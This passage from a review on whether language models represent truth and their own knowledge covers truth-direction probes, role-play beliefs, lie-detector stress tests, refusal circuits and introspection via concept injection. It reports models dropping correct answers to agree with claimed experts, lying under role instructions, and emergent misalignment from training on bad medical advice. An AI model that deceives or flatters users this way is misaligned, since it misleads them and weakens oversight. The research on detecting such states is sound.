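The lowest level is easy to find. Researchers can record a model's activations while it reads text about a concept such as bread, subtract its activations for other text, and add the difference to the model's activations later. The model then tends to write about bread. The added pattern does not represent any particular thing as being bread, so it is a fair example of a property represented on its own.

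The best evidence for predication comes from 2023, when Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt gave models sentences in which one person lived in the capital of France and another in the capital of Thailand. They found activations that linked each person to a place. Swapping these links also swapped the models' answers, which the difficulty of the question or the imitation of human speech would not explain.

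### Directions that separate true from false

The activations in one layer of a model are a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that simple true statements lie further along a certain direction in this space than false ones. A probe can therefore score a statement by its position along that direction. Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, which is how often it scores a random true statement above a random false one. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a probe that always gets the order backwards.

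Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how general such directions are in the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. They used statements that were true by definition, empirically, logically, ethically or within a work of fiction. A probe trained on any one kind also worked well on the others. But these probes scored about 0.55, barely better than guessing, when the model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. The researchers count these changed answers as lies, though the model may have treated the expert's opinion as evidence. A probe trained on all the material together worked well on every kind, including the changed answers.

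Because the direction also works for fiction, it is weak evidence that models represent factuality explicitly. It groups "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" with "Water boils at 100°C at sea level", so it seems to indicate something like "correct in its own setting" rather than "factual". Ying and colleagues also found narrower directions that worked for only one kind of truth, so the activations differ between kinds of truth.

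*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests the distinction more directly. It asks a model whether a named thing is real or fictional, and compares the probabilities the model assigns to those two words. The test pairs each fictional mineral with a real mineral and each fictional river with a real river, so a difference in topic cannot produce the result. But the real names may be more familiar to the model, and the test measures the model's answer instead of an internal state.

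#### Does difficulty explain the signal?

The difficulty of judging a statement cannot explain the basic result, because "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia" are equally easy to judge. But it does limit how far a probe generalises. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes on statements that need more or fewer steps to check. A probe trained on statements about two cities reached only 0.57 on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the information was present but in a different direction.

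The direction a probe finds also depends on the layer and the wording. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on statements like "Paris is in France" almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. We would expect this if the probe had learned whether a city and a country go together, since "Paris is not in Australia" is true even though they do not. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement, the direction was almost at right angles to the one found without the question. They tested only fairly small models, but a claim to have found *the* truth direction of any model should specify the layer and the wording.

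#### Does the model use the signal?

In 2023, researchers made models' answers more truthful by pushing their activations along a truth direction. Ying and colleagues later compared several directions in Llama 3.1 8B using 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Pushing along the narrow directions raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. The effects were smallest when the model initially favoured the wrong answer.

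The direction from which an observer can best read truth therefore does not help the model answer correctly. Ying and colleagues suggest that it may be a mixture of narrower directions that do help. By Dienes and Perner's definition, these narrower directions are better candidates for explicit representations, though their effects are small.

### Playing a part

Pretend play was the main evidence that children represent factuality, and language models can pretend too. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin. It compared false claims that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

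The researchers' probe gave false statements an average score of 0 and true ones an average of 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When the researchers presented such a claim as the model's own answer and asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the model defended 14% of the claims, compared with 65% of statements that were true both in the character's time and now. It often stayed in character while retracting a claim, so these retractions were not simply a result of dropping the role.

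Two other kinds of training had larger effects. One was a longer procedure for instilling a character's worldview. The other was training on bad medical advice, which can make a model give malicious responses in unrelated conversations (emergent misalignment).

| Training | Shift towards "true" | False claims defended | False claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
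| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others, because its shift was measured on false claims about historical atrocities, while its percentages cover a wider set of false claims. Still, the longer character training made the model defend its claims about as often as the medical advice did, although the shift was less than half as large. The signal and the behaviour are only loosely related. Within the role-playing models, a claim's score weakly predicted whether the model would defend it (a correlation of .21).

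Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track how likely a statement is to appear in text, which is another form of the objection about copying. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this objection in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, some given as the usual assistant and others in a role such as flat-earther or medieval physician. Most earlier probes separated the assistant's true answers from the role's false ones. But a probe could do this just by detecting the instruction to play a role, so the researchers also placed both answers after the same instruction.

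Further tests used cases where truth was separated from things that usually accompany it. In one, the wrong answer was more probable than the right one. In another, the model played a character with a private false belief, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13". In a third, the model had to answer in square brackets, and the right answer appeared in round brackets. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

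| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same role instruction | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| The researchers' new material | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first three probes seem to have learned partly whether the model was following instructions. The new training material included questions where the model was told to give the wrong answer and gave that answer a probability above 99%, so the resulting probe had to learn something other than what was likely to come next. Its perfect score against obedience is unsurprising, since its training separated correct answers from obedient ones. Its score with the role instruction is more impressive because the training contained no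 role-play.

This control largely answers the objection about copying, and difficulty cannot explain the result because both answers belong to the same question. But the experiment used only questions that the assistant normally answers correctly, so it cannot distinguish what is true from what the model would ordinarily say. Other confounds are also possible. In a newer model, Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on all three special tests but only 0.171 with the shared role instruction. The result from von Klinski and colleagues is good evidence that a role-playing model retains information about what is actually true. But they read the signal without altering it, so the result is not yet good evidence that the model uses the signal to keep fact and pretence apart.

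### Features for familiar names

The best-known result at the level of attitude is from *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active for athletes or films that the model could recall facts about, and others for those it could not.

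*Do I Know This Entity?* reports that changing these features could make the model refuse questions about people it knew, or invent details about people it did not know. The features interfered with the parts of the model that normally carry facts about a name to the point where the model produces its answer. Ferrando and colleagues concluded that models can have self-knowledge, meaning internal representations of their own capabilities.

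In the same year, Anthropic described a similar mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post that extends this work to other languages, the model refuses to answer by default, and features for known names suppress the refusal. The model can therefore give a wrong answer when a name is familiar but the fact is not. In Anthropic's example, the model was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and gave the title of a famous paper that other people had written.

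The objection about copying has little force here, because the researchers altered an internal state and saw the model stop or start answering, rather than relying on its statements about itself. The objection about difficulty is much stronger. One test in the previous section was to ask about a famous country whose capital the network had not learned. The Karpathy example is this kind of case, and the state followed the familiarity of the name rather than the model's knowledge of the fact.

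The forum post also reports that Gemma 2 2B, when asked in Arabic, places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and that altering the features still works on this wrong answer, so the features do not indicate that an answer is accurate. Because "familiar name" describes the question, they fit a procedural switch better than a representation of knowing. Ferrando and colleagues also found features that predicted wrong answers. These come closer to a representation of knowing, but harder questions could activate them too.

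### Whether to answer at all

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how ten models choose between answering and saying "I don't know". Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. They subtracted the highest score for a word that begins a refusal from the highest score for any other word. In 97.6% of cases, the difference was positive if the model went on to answer and negative if it went on to refuse.

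The difference was usually larger for answerable than for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81. Yet the models leaned towards answering an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, with individual models ranging from 11% to 41%. By strengthening and weakening parts of each model, the researchers traced the choice of whether to answer to typically about 5% of them. Earlier parts increased the tendency to answer, and later parts reduced it, often by too little. A small classifier that read the activations of these parts was correct 12 percentage points more often than the model's own scores were, so the models contained useful information that their choices did not fully reflect.

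However, the information may not be about the models' own knowledge. Some of the questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the answer. Nobody could have answered these questions properly, so a state that detects them need only represent something about the question or the passage. The controls in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments do not address this. A better test would use questions that one model can answer and another cannot, or test the same model before and after it learns the answer.

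### Stated confidence and accuracy

An older study used a similar design. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they knew the answer. Estimates for the same question rose when the researchers supplied a text containing relevant information. The team also compared two models trained on different data. Each gave higher estimates for questions that only it could answer than for questions that only the other could. The effect was small, but question difficulty alone would not produce it.

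The confidence a model states in writing can be far less accurate. In early 2025, Humanity's Last Exam asked leading models expert-level questions and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100%. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was more than 70 percentage points. The test was an extreme case because its questions were selected for being ones that existing models got wrong, and later models answer many more of them. Still, the result shows that a high confidence rating is not enough to establish that a model represents whether it knows the answer.

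A good match between confidence and accuracy would not be enough either. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that confidence can match accuracy even when it depends only on the evidence that produces the answer, as in Emma's case. To show more, researchers need to vary what the model knows while keeping the question the same, as Kadavath and colleagues did.

### Using a rule and stating it

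The human experiments on artificial grammars compared people's abilities with their knowledge of those abilities. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) adapted three artificial-language experiments for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini. OpenAI had trained o3-mini to reason step by step before replying.

In the first experiment, the models read short paragraphs containing nine invented nouns. Some nouns were regular, forming their plural with "-ka", and each of the others had its own ending. The models then had to give plurals for new nouns and explain how they had decided. The table gives results for two languages, one with five regular nouns and one with three.

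| | Used "-ka", five regular nouns | Used "-ka", three regular nouns | Runs that named "-ka" as regular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human adults | 65% | 52% | Not tested |
| o3-mini | 76% | 57% | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 5% | 0 of 30 |

With five regular nouns, GPT-4o used "-ka" fairly often but never identified it as the regular ending. It could have been repeating the most common ending in the text without knowing a rule, so this result does not show implicit knowledge.

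In the second experiment, the models read 24 sentences in which certain short words had to precede certain longer ones, and then judged 96 test sentences. GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the grammatical sentences and none of the ungrammatical ones. Yet it could not state which short words went with which longer ones, or correct sentences that broke this rule. This dissociation is sharper than the one in the first experiment. However, a model that accepted only sentences closely resembling the examples would behave the same way without having learned the rule.

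o3-mini rejected nearly everything. In some runs it explained that a sentence had to match one of the examples exactly, which fits its behaviour well. In others it said its responses rested on "an overall impression". People often say this in such experiments, and o3-mini behaved almost the same way whichever explanation it gave, so at least some of these reports may copy how people talk.

In the third experiment, the models classified strings of letters from an easier and a harder grammar and were told after each answer whether it was right. Like people, they improved with practice and did better on the easier grammar. They also did better on direct questions about the easier grammar. Ma and Xu treat this as implicit knowledge, but the difference in difficulty could explain why the models did better on both tasks. A correct answer to a direct question is also at least as good a sign of explicit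 knowledge as of implicit knowledge.

In all three experiments, the examples are still in the text that the model processes when it explains itself, so it can work out a rule at that point, whether or not that rule guided its earlier answers. Human experiments avoid this problem. Ma and Xu also did not ask for confidence ratings, so neither the guessing criterion nor the zero-correlation criterion applies. They could have asked the model after each answer how sure it was and what it had based the answer on, as Dienes and Scott did with people.

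### Predicting one's own behaviour

To represent the knower, a model needs different states for what it knows and what someone else knows. Researchers have mostly studied the related question of whether a model has information about itself that an outside observer lacks, which philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates this with hunger. You can tell that you are hungry without watching yourself eat, but other people have to infer it from what you do.

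The standard test is to train two models on the same data about the first model's behaviour. If the first model then predicts its own behaviour better than the second model predicts it, the first must have had information that was not in the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Felix Binder and colleagues found such an advantage when they asked models how they would behave in hypothetical situations. The test controls well for both objections, because the two models see the same questions and have both learned from human writing.

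But a model could have this advantage without representing any of its own states. As Singh and colleagues point out, it could simulate its answer. For example, when asked whether its reply to a question would begin with a vowel, it could start computing the reply and answer based on the first letter. This resembles the ascent routine, in which people answer a question about their beliefs by considering the world.

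The advantage does not always appear. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models with about eight billion parameters each to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. Training improved their predictions a great deal, but the models predicted themselves no better than they predicted each other. In a 2025 study, models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Their judgments matched their own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

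A third set of experiments concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. An early report suggested that a model could identify its own temperature. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) found that models judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same text, and that they tended to report a high temperature whenever the prompt had asked for a "crazy" sentence. This is the clearest evidence that a convincing self-report can come from cues that anyone could use. But it is weak evidence about other kinds of self-knowledge, because a model computes the scores for its next word before the temperature takes effect, so its only clue to the temperature is the words it has already written.

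*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that models can have privileged access in some tasks under favourable conditions, but not universally or reliably.

### Describing behaviour learned in training

Models can also describe habits that nobody has described to them. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to choose risky options, using examples that contained only choices and never mentioned risk-taking. The models later described themselves as fond of risk. They could not have copied that description from the examples, though they could have learned from human writing how people who make such choices describe themselves.

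Another experiment from 2025 makes that explanation less likely. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different features of the options. Singh and colleagues recount that the models reported these weights accurately, and that the experiment had strong controls against the models inferring them from the question. The models could not have learned the random weights from human writing, and the weights were unrelated to how hard a question looked.

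This answers both objections better than any of the self-prediction experiments do. But Plunkett and colleagues note that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens. The models would then know their own habits, much as people know that they prefer tea. Such knowledge is about the model, but it does not represent the model as knowing a particular fact.

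### Detecting a planted concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced in 2025, in which researchers change a model's activations directly. They tell the model that they may inject "thoughts" into its activations. On some trials they add the pattern for a concept, such as writing in capital letters, and on others they add nothing. They then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. The model sometimes reports the injection before it has written anything that could reveal the concept.

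Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected injections about 20% of the time, and did best when the pattern entered about two-thirds of the way through the layers. They rarely reported an injection when there was none. Every trial used the same question, so its difficulty cannot explain the difference in reports between trials with and without an injection, and human writing contains no clue to which trials had one.

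The result holds in other models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model usually denied an injection in its written answers, although the probabilities behind those answers distinguished trials with an injection from trials without one. Like a cautious person's claim to be guessing, the denial alone does not show that the information is absent. How often a model detects an injection also depends on the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that the concept patterns accounted for 44% of the variation in detection.

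Singh and colleagues proposed that the models detect only that something is unusual. To test this, they added trials with no injection, in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept with words such as "You are obsessed with X." Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced Lindsey's result with the original two kinds of trial, but they also reported an injection on many of the new ones. When the researchers added a third possible answer, that the prompt had manipulated the model, neither model could reliably distinguish this from a change to its activations. The researchers could not test Claude. In another critique, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found that models can detect an injection without being able to name the concept.

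Singh and colleagues raised a similar problem for experiments in which models learn to predict labels based on their own activations. In one experiment, the labels recorded whether a model relied on its own knowledge or on a contradictory statement in the prompt. Llama 3 70B predicted two such labels with 46% and 54% accuracy. A simple classifier that received only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 50% and 55%. The model therefore did not need access to its later activations to reach its accuracy.

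In terms of the hierarchy, the injection experiments may show only that the model represents a bare property, "unusual", without attributing it to its activations. The models that Lindsey and Singh and colleagues tested had no training that rewarded them for detecting injections, so the state that produces their reports probably does not have the function of indicating an injection. Other researchers have since trained models for this task, which could give a state that function. Even then, a model that detects an injected concept of bread has not represented that it knows anything about bread. To test whether a model represents that it knows something, an experiment would have to change whether the model knows a particular fact and check whether its report changes too.
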